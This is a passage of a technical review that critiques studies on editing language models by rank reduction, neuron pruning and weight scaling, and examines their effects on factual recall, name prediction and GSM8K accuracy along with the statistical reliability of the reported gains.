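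Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about bigrams in a separate experiment, where they trained models of the same total size to predict Shakespeare's character bigrams but divided the weights differently between attention and feed-forward layers. Models with fewer feed-forward weights had a higher loss. This task requires a different prediction for each character, so a constant preference isn't enough. But training lasted only 100 steps, so the result may reflect how quickly the layers learn bigrams rather than how well they can eventually store them.

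Chen and colleagues suggest that their account could extend beyond the last token. Attention can bring in the previous few tokens by position alone, and a feed-forward layer could then learn n-grams, associations with several tokens in a row. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on the recall task. The extension also makes their definition of reasoning less clear, since an n-gram prediction combines several tokens of the prompt. A stronger test would make the noise token depend on the two tokens before the prediction and score the model at every position. The feed-forward layer would then have to learn a real association, with attention supplying part of the input.

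Other work suggests that associations can also be stored outside feed-forward layers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) trained small models to memorise artificial facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an answer. Accuracy depended on the total number of attention and feed-forward weights, so models with fewer feed-forward weights could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if they had more attention weights. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, an analysis of early training on natural text, describes each set of weights as a combination of simple text statistics, including bigrams. Attention may therefore be able to learn to predict "the" after "in", but more slowly than feed-forward layers.

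Another gap is that Theorem 1 covers only one training step. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) address this in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*. On a variant of the task, they prove that after enough steps the feed-forward layer favours # and attention favours the answer. But they fix the form of the weight matrices in advance, and in that form the feed-forward layer can change only the logit of #, so the division of labour is even more clearly part of the design than in the original study.

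In their experiments, five of the six models whose feed-forward layer received only the last position failed to reach the lowest possible loss, including the one that matches Chen and colleagues' simplified model. Six of the seven models whose feed-forward layer also received attention's output succeeded. Their proof suggests a reason for the difference. With the kind of attention they analyse, the answer's logit rises with the number of times the answer appears after Q. To keep # at a fixed probability, the feed-forward layer has to raise the logit of # by the same amount, which it can do only by using information from the context.

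Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also tested whether attention had learned a general copying rule. They trained models with only four possible answers, then replaced the answer with a token that had never been an answer in training. Only models whose weights had their whole form fixed in advance could copy it. Chen and colleagues used all 65 characters as answers during training, so their 98% accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned a general rule or one that works only for familiar answers.

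## What happens in pretrained models, from early training to grade-school mathematics

Chen and colleagues also looked for the competition between # and the answer in models trained on ordinary text, where the word "the" corresponds to #. Most of these measurements use Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 versions, called checkpoints, at different points in training.

### "Madrid is located in"

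For this prompt, the researchers reduced the input matrix of the last of Pythia-1B's 16 feed-forward layers to 1.25% of its maximum rank. The table shows the five tokens with the highest probabilities under the full model.

| Next token | Full model | After rank reduction |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| "Spain" | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| "a" | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| "southern" | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| "northern" | 2.1% | 4.6% |

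Most of the change comes from lower probabilities for "the" and "a". But if the edit had only redistributed their lost probability among all other tokens, in proportion to each token's existing probability, "Spain" would have reached about 18%, not 30%. The discarded components therefore also slightly lowered the probability of "Spain" relative to other words.

The five tokens in the table have a combined probability of 69% before the edit and 42% after it, so the edited model puts more than half of its probability on other words. "Spain" is its top prediction, but with low confidence.

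One prompt is weak evidence, and Chen and colleagues added 20 more, such as "The Great Wall is located in". They tested Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In all three, the edit made "the" much less likely relative to the expected answer. Some prompts have several good answers, but the list accepts only one, such as Chile for the Andes, which extend through seven countries. On such prompts, a higher score may mean only that the model names a place immediately.

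### Naming the indirect object

In the other task, the answer is in the prompt. After "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John". Chen and colleagues wrote "a store" so that the model couldn't copy "the" from the prompt. The four most likely next tokens for GPT-2 Small, an older 12-layer model, were "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". Reducing the input matrix in layer 9, 10 or 11 to between 10% and 80% of its rank made both "them" and "the" less likely.

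The main test used Pythia-1B and 100 sentences of this kind with random names. At 14,000 training steps, the right name's average probability was 2.3 times that of "the" before the edit and 12.3 times after it. The edit therefore mostly widened an existing gap, whereas in the Madrid example it changed the answer.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model chooses Mary over John, which is the hard part of the task. It would rise just as much if the edit raised the probabilities of both names equally. As with the Madrid prompt, "the" counts as an error only because the test requires a different kind of word.

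The figure of 14,000 steps may be a mistake. Pythia was trained for 143,000 steps, and the Madrid ratios that Chen and colleagues give for step 14,000 (0.16 before the edit and 11.3 after) match the table above, which names no checkpoint. The possible mistake matters little, because they also tested the final checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B on the name task, and the edit again made "the" less likely while the right name stayed likely.

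### How the researchers chose the edits

An appendix lists the edits, including those for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | Model | Matrix | Layer | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Pythia-410M | input | 22 of 24 | 2% |
| Names | Pythia-1B | input | 11 of 16 | 0.8% |
| Facts | Pythia-1B | input | 16 of 16 | 1.25% |
| Facts | Pythia-1.4B | input | 24 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-2.8B | input | 32 of 32 | 4% |
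| GSM8K | Phi-3 | output | 28 of 32 | 2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | output | 27 of 32 | 2% |

For Pythia and GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer, matrix and rank for each dataset. They describe no separate validation set, so the Pythia results may come from the same prompts that guided the search. That makes the effect sizes unreliable. A drop from 49.9% to 2.7% is too large to come from rounding, but it is the best result of a search rather than a typical one.

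The two Pythia-1B edits both suppress "the" but are in different layers. If one feed-forward layer stored a general preference for "the", the same edit should have worked best for both tasks. Perhaps the model stores "to the" and "in the" separately, or perhaps the name task requires something from the last layer that the Madrid prompt doesn't.

### Is recalling a fact reasoning?

Chen and colleagues count both tasks as in-context reasoning. This is reasonable for the names task, since attention can copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. But "Spain" doesn't appear in the Madrid prompt, so the model has to get it from its weights, probably using the middle feed-forward layers that Meng and colleagues identified.

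If so, the Madrid result shows one feed-forward memory outweighing another, rather than attention's reasoning outweighing a feed-forward habit. The three factual edits fit this account, since all of them are in the last layer, well above the middle. GPT-J showed a similar pattern on CounterFact, where removing components hurt performance in the early feed-forward layers and improved it in the late ones. These results support a division by depth at least as well as a division between attention and feed-forward layers. Applying the same edit to the middle layers of Pythia-1B would be a simple test. If the probability of "Spain" fell relative to other countries, that would be evidence that the fact depends on those layers.

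A model could also meet the definition without combining a subject with a relation. "Madrid" and "Spain" often appear close together in text, so a model that raised "Spain" after every mention of Madrid would complete this prompt correctly without using the words "is located". The 20 extra prompts have the same weakness, because every answer is a place closely tied to the subject. One could rule this out by asking several questions about the same subject, such as which country Madrid is in and which river runs through it.

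The name task is therefore the better evidence about in-context reasoning, even though the Madrid numbers are more striking.

### What Pythia learns first

Pythia-1B began to predict "the" with high probability after about 10 training steps, both for the Madrid prompt and for the name sentences. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so this took roughly 20 million of the 300 billion tokens in the full training run. On the name task, the rest of the learning went as follows:

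- Up to about step 1,000, the model kept predicting "the" and gave the two names almost the same probability.
- From about step 500, the right name started to become more likely.
- After step 2,000, the model preferred the right name to both "the" and the other name. Rank reduction began to help at this point.

The Madrid prompt followed the same order, with "the" first and "Spain" much later. The timing of the edit's benefit fits the idea that the edit uncovers an answer the model already has, since the model didn't have the answer before step 2,000.

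To check that the model had learned to follow prepositions with "the", Chen and colleagues tested 30 prepositions on their own and 40 unfinished sentences ending in a preposition. In three Pythia models, "the" became one of the top predictions after about 10 training steps. However, "the" is so common that a model that had learned only how common each word is would also rank it highly after any word. The small transformer had the same problem, because its feed-forward layer predicted # after every character, not just after Q. Testing words that "the" rarely follows, such as "my" or "very", would show when the model learns to predict "the" specifically after prepositions.

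The order of learning is consistent with the theory that feed-forward layers pick up such associations first, but other parts of Pythia could have learned them just as early, so it doesn't show where the model stores the association with "the". Even the token vectors and the final matrix can store bigrams, and Pythia's training adjusts both, unlike the training of the small transformer. Locating the association requires an intervention, such as removing each attention layer and each feed-forward layer in turn at step 100 to see which removal lowers the probability of "the".

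We have better evidence about where the right name comes from. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-mover heads, the parts of an attention layer that find the correct name and copy it to the last position, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (about steps 1,000 to 4,000), during or just before the rise in performance. Experiments that changed the signals between parts of the model confirmed that such heads contribute to the answer. So attention seems to supply the name, and it learns to do so hundreds of steps after "the" has become the default.

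Tigges and colleagues also found attention heads that lower the probability of the wrong name, which shows that a model can suppress a competing word without any edit to its feed-forward layers.

### Grade-school mathematics

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting one name is far from what most people mean by reasoning. They therefore tested rank reduction on GSM8K, whose problems usually take three or four simple steps. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model then writes out its own steps and an answer. In a typical example, a grove has 15 trees before workers plant more and 21 afterward, so they planted 6.

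The models were Phi-3, a small Microsoft model already trained for conversation, and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base version only continues text, while the Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit, with the change in brackets.

| Worked examples | Phi-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
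| 1 | 56.0 → 66.1 (+10.1) | 44.7 → 46.1 (+1.4) | 72.6 → 73.6 (+1.0) |
| 2 | 72.2 → 74.4 (+2.2) | 50.0 → 50.7 (+0.7) | 74.7 → 75.6 (+0.9) |
| 4 | 78.2 → 77.0 (−1.2) | 57.6 → 55.9 (−1.7) | 78.5 → 77.7 (−0.8) |
| 8 | 82.7 → 82.3 (−0.4) | 56.0 → 53.8 (−2.2) | 79.7 → 77.0 (−2.7) |

These are no longer strong scores. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports 95.1% for OpenAI's o1-mini and a full test set of 1,319 problems. If Chen and colleagues used all of them, the standard error of a single score is 1.4 percentage points at 56% and 1.0 at 82.7%. The standard error of a change between two scores depends on how many problems the model gets right in one condition but not the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this error is usually about as large as that of a single score.

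A similar figure comes from *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which tested the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B with no worked examples and with eight. The two scores differed by a single problem, yet the model solved 183 problems in only one of the two conditions. If an edit changed that many results, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{183}/1319$, or 1.0 percentage points.

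By this measure, Phi-3's gain with one example is about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. None of the four Llama gains is much larger than one standard error. The largest loss, 2.7 points for the Instruct version with eight examples, is about 2.4 standard errors, which is not remarkable for the worst of twelve comparisons.

The direction of the changes is more informative. All six are positive with one or two examples, and all six are negative with four or eight. The comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same problems and two of the models are closely related. Still, a pattern this regular is unlikely to be pure noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which would show how much of the pattern is real.

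### False associations or a missing format

Chen and colleagues suggest that the edit may help by removing "spurious distributional associations". Or it may move the model toward the expected answer format, which a few more examples would have taught it anyway.

Phi-3's unedited scores support the format explanation. A second worked example raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 72.2%, a larger gain than the edit produced. One more easy problem probably couldn't teach the model that much arithmetic, but it could show it how to set out an answer. Phi-3 can already solve these problems. The smallest version, which has the same number of layers as the model in this test, scored 82.5% in Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), and closely related models scored 83.7% in *GSM-Symbolic* and 80.7% in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

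Phi-3 is also unusually sensitive to prompt formatting. Microsoft found that putting two hash signs before the question noticeably improved Phi-3's results on many benchmarks. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) reports that the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 solved only 2.5% of a set of eighth-grade problems when given the same prompt as two other models, but cautions that the prompt may not have matched Phi-3's conversation format. A similar mismatch could also have lowered Phi-3's one-example score on GSM8K, leaving more room for the edit to improve it.

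Cheng and colleagues show how much answer format can affect scores on this benchmark. Common scoring programs take the last number in a response as the answer, so they sometimes picked the wrong number when the prompt asked models to put the answer in a box. Worked examples seemed to improve accuracy, but once the researchers corrected the scoring, strong models did about as well or better without them. Under the original scoring, even examples whose questions and solutions were replaced by "xxx" helped, as long as they ended with the phrase "So the answer is". But in older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, real examples improved accuracy even with corrected scoring, so examples can teach models more than format.

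The two explanations overlap. A habit of opening with a chatty phrase, or of adding another sentence with a number in it after the answer, is itself a learned association, and removing it would fix the format. Reading the solutions that changed from wrong to right would show whether the edited model gets more of the arithmetic right, as the claim about reasoning requires. If the working was already correct and only the final answer was misread, the edit improved the format. Changes in the steps themselves would be better evidence of improved reasoning.

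The losses with four and eight examples suggest that the discarded components contain more than spurious associations, since removing only those should help or make no difference, however many examples the prompt contains. The components probably also carry something the model uses when it has enough examples.

In all three models, adding a second example to the prompt raised accuracy more than editing the model did. The edit would make practical sense only where a slightly longer prompt would take too much compute.

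## Pruning the neurons that push hardest for an answer

While pruning methods usually remove the neurons that matter least, to make a model smaller, Ali and colleagues remove those that contribute most to the model's preferred answer. They report that this raises accuracy on multiple-choice tests in four models. In their explanation, some of the removed neurons, which they call domain-specific-mechanism neurons, rely on cues that worked in one dataset but mislead the model in another.

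### How the method scores and removes neurons

For a given question, let $M(w)$ be the highest logit that the model gives to any token when neuron $j$ has weight $w$. The method measures how much the neuron contributes to this logit with integrated gradients, a technique originally designed to show which parts of an input a prediction depends on:

$$A_j = w_j \int_0^1 M'(t\,w_j)\, dt$$

Here $A_j$ is the neuron's score, $w_j$ is its trained weight, $t$ scales that weight from zero to full strength, and $M'$ is the derivative of the top logit with respect to the weight. (A neuron has a row of weights, but the formula treats them as one number.) An ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change near full strength, which can be misleading. Suppose raising a neuron from zero to half strength lifts the top logit from 5 to 7, and raising it further changes nothing. The gradient at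 full strength is 0, but the integral is 2, the neuron's whole contribution.

If $t$ scales only one neuron, the score equals the top logit with the neuron minus the top logit without it. The actual calculation is probably less exact. Scoring all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B takes 4.7 seconds per example, which is too fast to test each one separately, so the program probably scales many neurons together and divides their joint effect among them.

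The full procedure is:

1. Pick ten training examples at random and score every neuron on each, using the model's top token whether or not it is right.
2. Average each neuron's ten scores.
3. Set the highest-scoring 5% of neurons in one layer to zero and measure the model's accuracy.
4. Restore them, then try 10%, 15% and so on up to 40%, in every layer.
5. Keep the most accurate edit.

Neurons can be scored without labeled data, but the search needs labels because it measures accuracy against the right answers. Ali and colleagues nevertheless describe one of their results as "without requiring labeled data". The edits are small compared with the whole model. Removing 25% of the neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B deletes 3,584 neurons, or 0.8% of the total.

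### Results on four models

The tests include BoolQ and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. In SST2 and SST5, the model classifies the sentiment of a text using two and five labels, respectively. In XNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Balanced COPA, it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after pruning. All four models had already been trained to follow instructions.

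| Dataset | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 63.11 → 63.78 | 59.34 → 61.03 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 65.66 → 70.45 |
| MMLU | 44.90 → 49.68 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 70.17 → 74.59 |
| SST2 | 88.63 → 93.54 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 87.61 → 90.36 |
| BoolQ | 70.52 → 78.12 | 75.19 → 82.35 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 82.04 → 84.43 |
| SST5 | not reported | 48.83 → 50.70 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 42.53 → 52.85 |
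| Balanced COPA | 70.80 → 74.40 | 88.80 → 95.20 | 93.20 → 95.40 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

Accuracy rose in all 23 cases, by a median of 3.2 points. A few of the gains could be due to chance. Qwen's gain on Balanced COPA is three questions out of 500, and Llama 2's gain on XNLI is about one standard error. But the tests have between 500 and 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain most of the others.

Ali and colleagues also compared pruning with steering on Llama 2. Steering adjusts activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. One such method is SADI, from *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024), which finds the activations that differ most between positive and negative examples and rescales them for each new input. Pruning beat the best of five steering variants by 1.3 to 1.9 points on MMLU, SST2 and BoolQ, but three of the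 five beat pruning on XNLI. On a version of COPA in eight other languages, pruning gained 2.8 points on average and the two best SADI variants each gained 5.0, although SADI used many more labelled examples.

Supervised fine-tuning on the complete training sets did much better, with 88.75% on BoolQ, 96.70% on SST2 and 90.07% on XNLI. On XNLI it gained 27 points, while pruning gained less than one.

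### Choosing among 256 edits with ten examples

With 32 layers and eight percentages, the search compares 256 edits. (The pseudocode goes up to 50%, which would make it 320.) Accuracy on ten examples can take only eleven values, so many edits must tie. If every edit had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the share with a perfect score would be

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 27 of the 256. Edits to the same model tend to make the same errors, so the real number could be quite different. Ali and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. LASER's search on epistemic reasoning was noisy even with 400 examples.

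Some appendix results suggest that the choice hardly matters. Across five random sets of ten examples, Llama 3.1 averaged 82.9% on BoolQ, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Every percentage from 10% to 35% gave an accuracy between 80.8% and 82.3%. If many edits help about equally, picking among them at random does little harm. But the repeated runs cover only one model and one dataset.

Another appendix result is harder to explain. Ali and colleagues tried using only examples that Llama 3.1 already answered correctly. The unedited model scores 100% on these, so a helpful edit can't score higher than a harmless one. Yet accuracy on BoolQ rose to 85.25%, higher than with random examples. Perhaps an unstated tie-breaking rule happened to favour good edits, or the researchers chose the edit using other examples. Their method section mentions a "held-out validation set", but the introduction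 and an appendix describe using the same examples for both scoring and selection. A separate set would make the result easier to understand, but the method would then need more than ten examples.

When the search used only examples that the model got wrong, accuracy on SST2 fell to 87.50%, below the unedited model's 88.87%. This is expected, since the search then rewards any edit that changes the model's answers on those examples, even if the edit also makes right answers wrong.

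The reported settings match the best test results surprisingly well. For Llama 2 on SST2, the edit to layer 10 corrected both errors among the ten examples and had the lowest test error of any layer. For Llama 3.1 on SST2, the reported 92.14% is the best result among the percentages tested, although 30% and 35% came within 0.1 points of it, a difference too small to detect with ten examples. Using ten examples also gave Llama 2 its best test score on BoolQ, a gain of 7.6 points, while using 15, 20, 25 or 50 gave gains of 5.7 to 5.8.

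This could be luck, or test scores may have influenced the choice of standard settings. If they did, that would inflate the gains, probably by a point or two on BoolQ, but wouldn't account for all of them.

### The random-pruning control

To check that the choice of neurons matters, Ali and colleagues also pruned neurons at random. In Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen, the scores after random pruning were within 0.04 points of the unedited model's in all 18 comparisons, and identical to two decimals in 12. They don't say how many neurons they removed.

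If the number had been in the thousands, as in the targeted edits, we would expect the score to move more. If random pruning made 1% of the 14,000 MMLU answers switch between right and wrong, the score would typically move by about 12 questions, or 0.08 points, even if improvements and errors were equally likely. But the scores for Llama 3.1 and Mistral stayed the same.

Averaging may be part of the explanation. Qwen's score on Balanced COPA rose from 96.80% to 96.81%. Each of the 500 questions is worth 0.2 points, so unless 96.81% is a typo, it must be an average of at least 14 runs. Averaging cancels some of the random variation, but it would be unlikely to produce 12 exact matches unless each run changed very few answers. In the Llama 2 control, by contrast, the Balanced COPA score fell by 4.8 points.

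If the random edit was small, that would explain why the scores stayed flat. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) silenced or doubled 100 random neurons in Llama 2 7B, about 0.03% of the total, and accuracy hardly changed. A fair control would remove as many neurons as the targeted edit. It would also go through the same search over layers and percentages, because otherwise only the targeted edit benefits from being the best of 256 settings.

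### Do the pruned neurons hold shortcuts?

A neuron that detects the right answer and one that responds to a misleading keyword raise the top logit in the same way, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Because accuracy rose after pruning, Ali and colleagues infer that the pruned neurons relied on spurious cues, but several other changes could also raise accuracy.

One problem is that the score uses only the top logit, not its lead over the other options. A neuron that adds 1 to the logits of both "yes" and "no" gets a high score, even though it doesn't affect the choice. Li and colleagues avoid this by measuring the probability of the correct option relative to the wrong ones. They also shuffle the options, so that a neuron can't score well just by making the letter A more likely.

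With this measure, silencing up to 100 "bad" neurons in Llama 2 7B raised accuracy by 10.8% of its original value, averaged over four tasks. Silencing up to 100 "good" ones reduced it by 42.1%. This is better evidence that some neurons work against the right answer, although each task had only 100 test questions. Li and colleagues also found that the same neuron can help on one task and hurt on another, so a neuron that is "bad" for one task isn't necessarily harmful to reasoning in general.

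The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the gains. For BoolQ, Ali and colleagues give the model a passage and a question, but ask "Is the answer to the question encapsulated in the passage?" The passages normally contain the answer, so a model that took the prompt literally would answer "yes" even when the correct label was "no". An edit that weakened its preference for "yes" would raise accuracy without improving its understanding of the passage. Both Llama models gained most on BoolQ. The XNLI prompt has a different flaw, since it offers "unclusive" as one of the three answers.

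*UniBias* (2024) checks for such preferences by converting the outputs of individual feed-forward neurons and attention heads into logits for the labels, then looking for neurons and heads that favour some labels over others. Applying this to the pruned neurons would show whether they mainly supported one label. The control suggested for LASER, adding a constant to one label's logit, would be a simpler check.

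Scoring and pruning neurons in the gate gave Llama 3.1 a higher BoolQ score (82.35%) than doing so in the up projection (81.84%). Ali and colleagues suggest that the unwanted mechanisms may be concentrated in the gate. But a gated neuron's value is the product of its gate and up-projection outputs, so setting its weights in either matrix to zero removes the neuron completely. The difference must come from which neurons were chosen, not from where a mechanism is stored.

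Ali and colleagues chose and tested each edit on the same dataset. The most important missing test is whether an edit chosen on one dataset also improves accuracy on others, as it should if the pruned neurons hold cues that interfere with general reasoning.

### Copying neurons

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, does test transfer. It uses prompts that contain a few worked examples, such as "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →". Each number is how many vowels the name has, so the correct answer is 3. A model that answers 2 or 1 has made a copying error, a wrong answer that matches the answer in one of the examples.

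To find the neurons responsible, the researchers collected vowel-counting prompts on which the model made such errors. They applied integrated gradients to the size of the gap between the probability of the correct answer and the combined probability of the answers in the examples. They then removed the top 1% to 10% of neurons in one layer, using other vowel-counting prompts to choose the layer and percentage. They tested the model with this same edit on 18 different tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals.

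Accuracy usually rose or stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for models with 124 million to 560 million parameters.

| Model and task | One example | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, next letter | 2 → 15 | 17 → 55 | 46 → 68 |
| OPT-350M, upper case | 24 → 51 | 72 → 87 | 92 → 97 |
| BLOOM-560M, past tense | 36 → 47 | 44 → 58 | 58 → 67 |
| GPT-2 Small, country of a landmark | 18 → 18 | 16 → 16 | 20 → 20 |

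The researchers selected the neurons using only vowel counting, so the gains can't come from fitting the edit to each test. This makes them better evidence of a fault shared across tasks than the 2025 results are. The gain on the upper-case task shrinks as the prompt includes more examples, much as Phi-3's gain from rank reduction did on GSM8K, but GPT-2 Small still gains 22 points on the next-letter task with four examples.

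The study also casts doubt on the score that Ali and colleagues used later. When the researchers applied integrated gradients to the model's top prediction instead of the gap, the average gain across three models and two tasks fell from 8.0 points to 2.6. Almost all of the remaining gain came from GPT-2 Small on antonyms. As a control, removing the same percentage of neurons at random gave an average gain of 0.2 points, although individual scores changed by up to 10 points. The later method may compensate for its weaker score by searching for the best edit on each task.

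The copied answer comes from earlier in the prompt, so copying isn't a distributional association as Chen and colleagues define it. Attention presumably retrieves that answer, and the pruned feed-forward neurons make the model more likely to output it. Feed-forward layers can therefore also support unwanted behavior that depends on context.

### When influential neurons are essential

Removing a model's most influential neurons can also destroy it. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and silenced them one after another. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, "Paris" was still the top answer for the capital of France after two neurons were silenced, with a probability of 46%. Silencing a third reduced that probability to 0.0005%. All three were in the output matrices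 of feed-forward layers. Ali and colleagues' search should reject edits this damaging, so their results don't show that influential neurons are usually harmful.

In April 2026, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, tested the more conventional approach on versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or code. They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{distractor}}}{\sigma_n + \epsilon}$$

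The two averages measure how active the neuron is on the target task and on unrelated questions and dialogue. The denominator is the standard deviation of the neuron's activity plus a tiny constant. Siam and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest scores from every layer and measured accuracy on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on 164 programming problems for the code models.

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
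|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 15% | 89.2 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy fell at every pruning level in all four models, and fine-tuning after pruning never restored the original score. Siam and colleagues place the limit of robustness at 15% to 20% of neurons pruned, beyond which accuracy falls faster and the models more often repeat themselves without stopping. That limit is too high for the code models, the smaller of which lost 15 points with only 5% of its neurons pruned.

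One reason for the losses is that neurons with low selectivity can still be important. As Siam and colleagues point out, a neuron with an average activity of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on dialogue can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is much more active on mathematics. The score is still useful, because removing random neurons did more damage than removing low-scoring ones. Removing the 10% with the highest scores reduced accuracy on the target task to almost zero, while the answers to unrelated questions changed much less.

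This last result seems to contradict the gains that Ali and colleagues report from removing top-scoring neurons, but Siam and colleagues made a much larger edit. They removed 10% of the neurons in every layer, whereas removing 40% of one layer in a 32-layer model deletes only 1.25% of the total. Their models also had to write complete solutions, where a single mistake can make the final answer wrong, while the multiple-choice tests require only a label. Pruning one layer with Ali and colleagues' method and testing the model on GSM8K would show whether their gains extend to multi-step reasoning.

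## Strengthening weights and neurons that help

Siam and colleagues found that removing the neurons most selective for mathematics cut math accuracy to almost zero. If a small part of a model matters that much, strengthening it might raise accuracy. Christ and colleagues tried this by multiplying selected weights, and Akhtar and colleagues by multiplying neuron activations while the model runs. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead retrained selected parts of the model.

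### Weights that matter only for mathematics

Christ and colleagues call their method MathNeuro. It needs only forward passes, so it computes no gradients:

1. Run the model on 500 problems from the GSM8K training set and on 500 examples of another task, either MMLU or a reading comprehension dataset called RACE.
2. Give every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers one score for mathematics and one for the other task.
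3. In each layer, take the top $K$ percent of weights for mathematics and discard any that are also in the top $K$ percent for the other task.
4. Multiply the remaining weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested.

The score of a weight on one example is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of the weight's input at every token, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.2 with an input norm of 10 scores 2, while a weight of 1 with an input norm of 0.5 scores only 0.5. The score measures how much a weight contributes, not whether the contribution helps. A weight that makes wrong answers more likely can score as highly as one that makes right answers more likely.

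In Llama 3.2 1B, with $K = 15$, the selected weights made up 1.5% of the model when the other task was MMLU and 1.8% when it was RACE. Every block contained a similar number of them. Christ and colleagues conclude that the model distributes mathematical reasoning across its depth, but the method makes an even spread likely because step 3 takes the same percentage from every layer.

They don't report how many of the selected weights are in feed-forward layers. Those layers hold about 83% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B's blocks, so they would contain about that share of the selected weights if selection were proportional to layer size.

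### A gain of three to six points

The abstract reports that scaling improves GSM8K performance by a relative 4% to 17%, which an appendix gives as 3 to 6 percentage points. The test used 200 questions. At an accuracy of 50%, that gives a standard error of 3.5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two versions of a model is usually about as large. Most of the gains are therefore within two standard errors. The researchers repeated each edit five times, using different examples to choose the weights, but they tested on the same 200 questions each time, so the repeats don't reduce this error.

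They also reported the best value of $K$ for each model, tried four or five scaling factors, and mentioned no separate validation set. The best $K$ was unstable. For Phi 1.5, it was 0.1% or less on GSM8K but 15% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. If $K$ reflected how much of the model is specific to mathematics, the two values should be closer. Still, accuracy rose in all five models, and every scaling factor in the search helped on GSM8K. A small real gain is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

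Scaling the same number of random weights also helped some models, though not consistently. RACE and MMLU scores hardly changed after any of the scaling edits, which shows that the edits were mild. It doesn't show that MathNeuro is specific to mathematics, because the scores also hardly changed when random weights were scaled.

A higher score can also include correct answers reached through faulty working. In one published example, two partners split a profit in the ratio 2:5, the larger share is \$2,500, and the other partner spends \$200 of his share. The unedited Llama 3.2 1B failed, while an edited version correctly answered \$800. But the edited model set up the wrong proportion, then happened to cancel that mistake by solving $2x = 2{,}500 \times 7$ as $x = 3{,}500$ instead of 8,750.

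### Deleting the same weights

Deletion has a much clearer effect. When Christ and colleagues set the selected weights to zero, all five models lost nearly all their accuracy on GSM8K, while their RACE and MMLU scores fell about as much as after deleting random weights.

At least part of the damage from deletion seems specific to mathematics. The GSM8K result alone could reflect damage to writing, because GSM8K requires a written solution, whereas RACE and MMLU require only a choice between options. After deletion, Llama 3.2 1B answered a question about saving for a wallet by repeating that Betty's grandparents gave her \$15. But the same edited model could still write a coherent paragraph about a medical question, and deletion also ruined performance on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test.

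Deletion shows that the model needs these weights. It doesn't show that they are too weak, which is what scaling them up assumes.

### Retraining the parts that favour a correct step

Prakash and colleagues work with a model's own right and wrong solutions. Their method has three steps:

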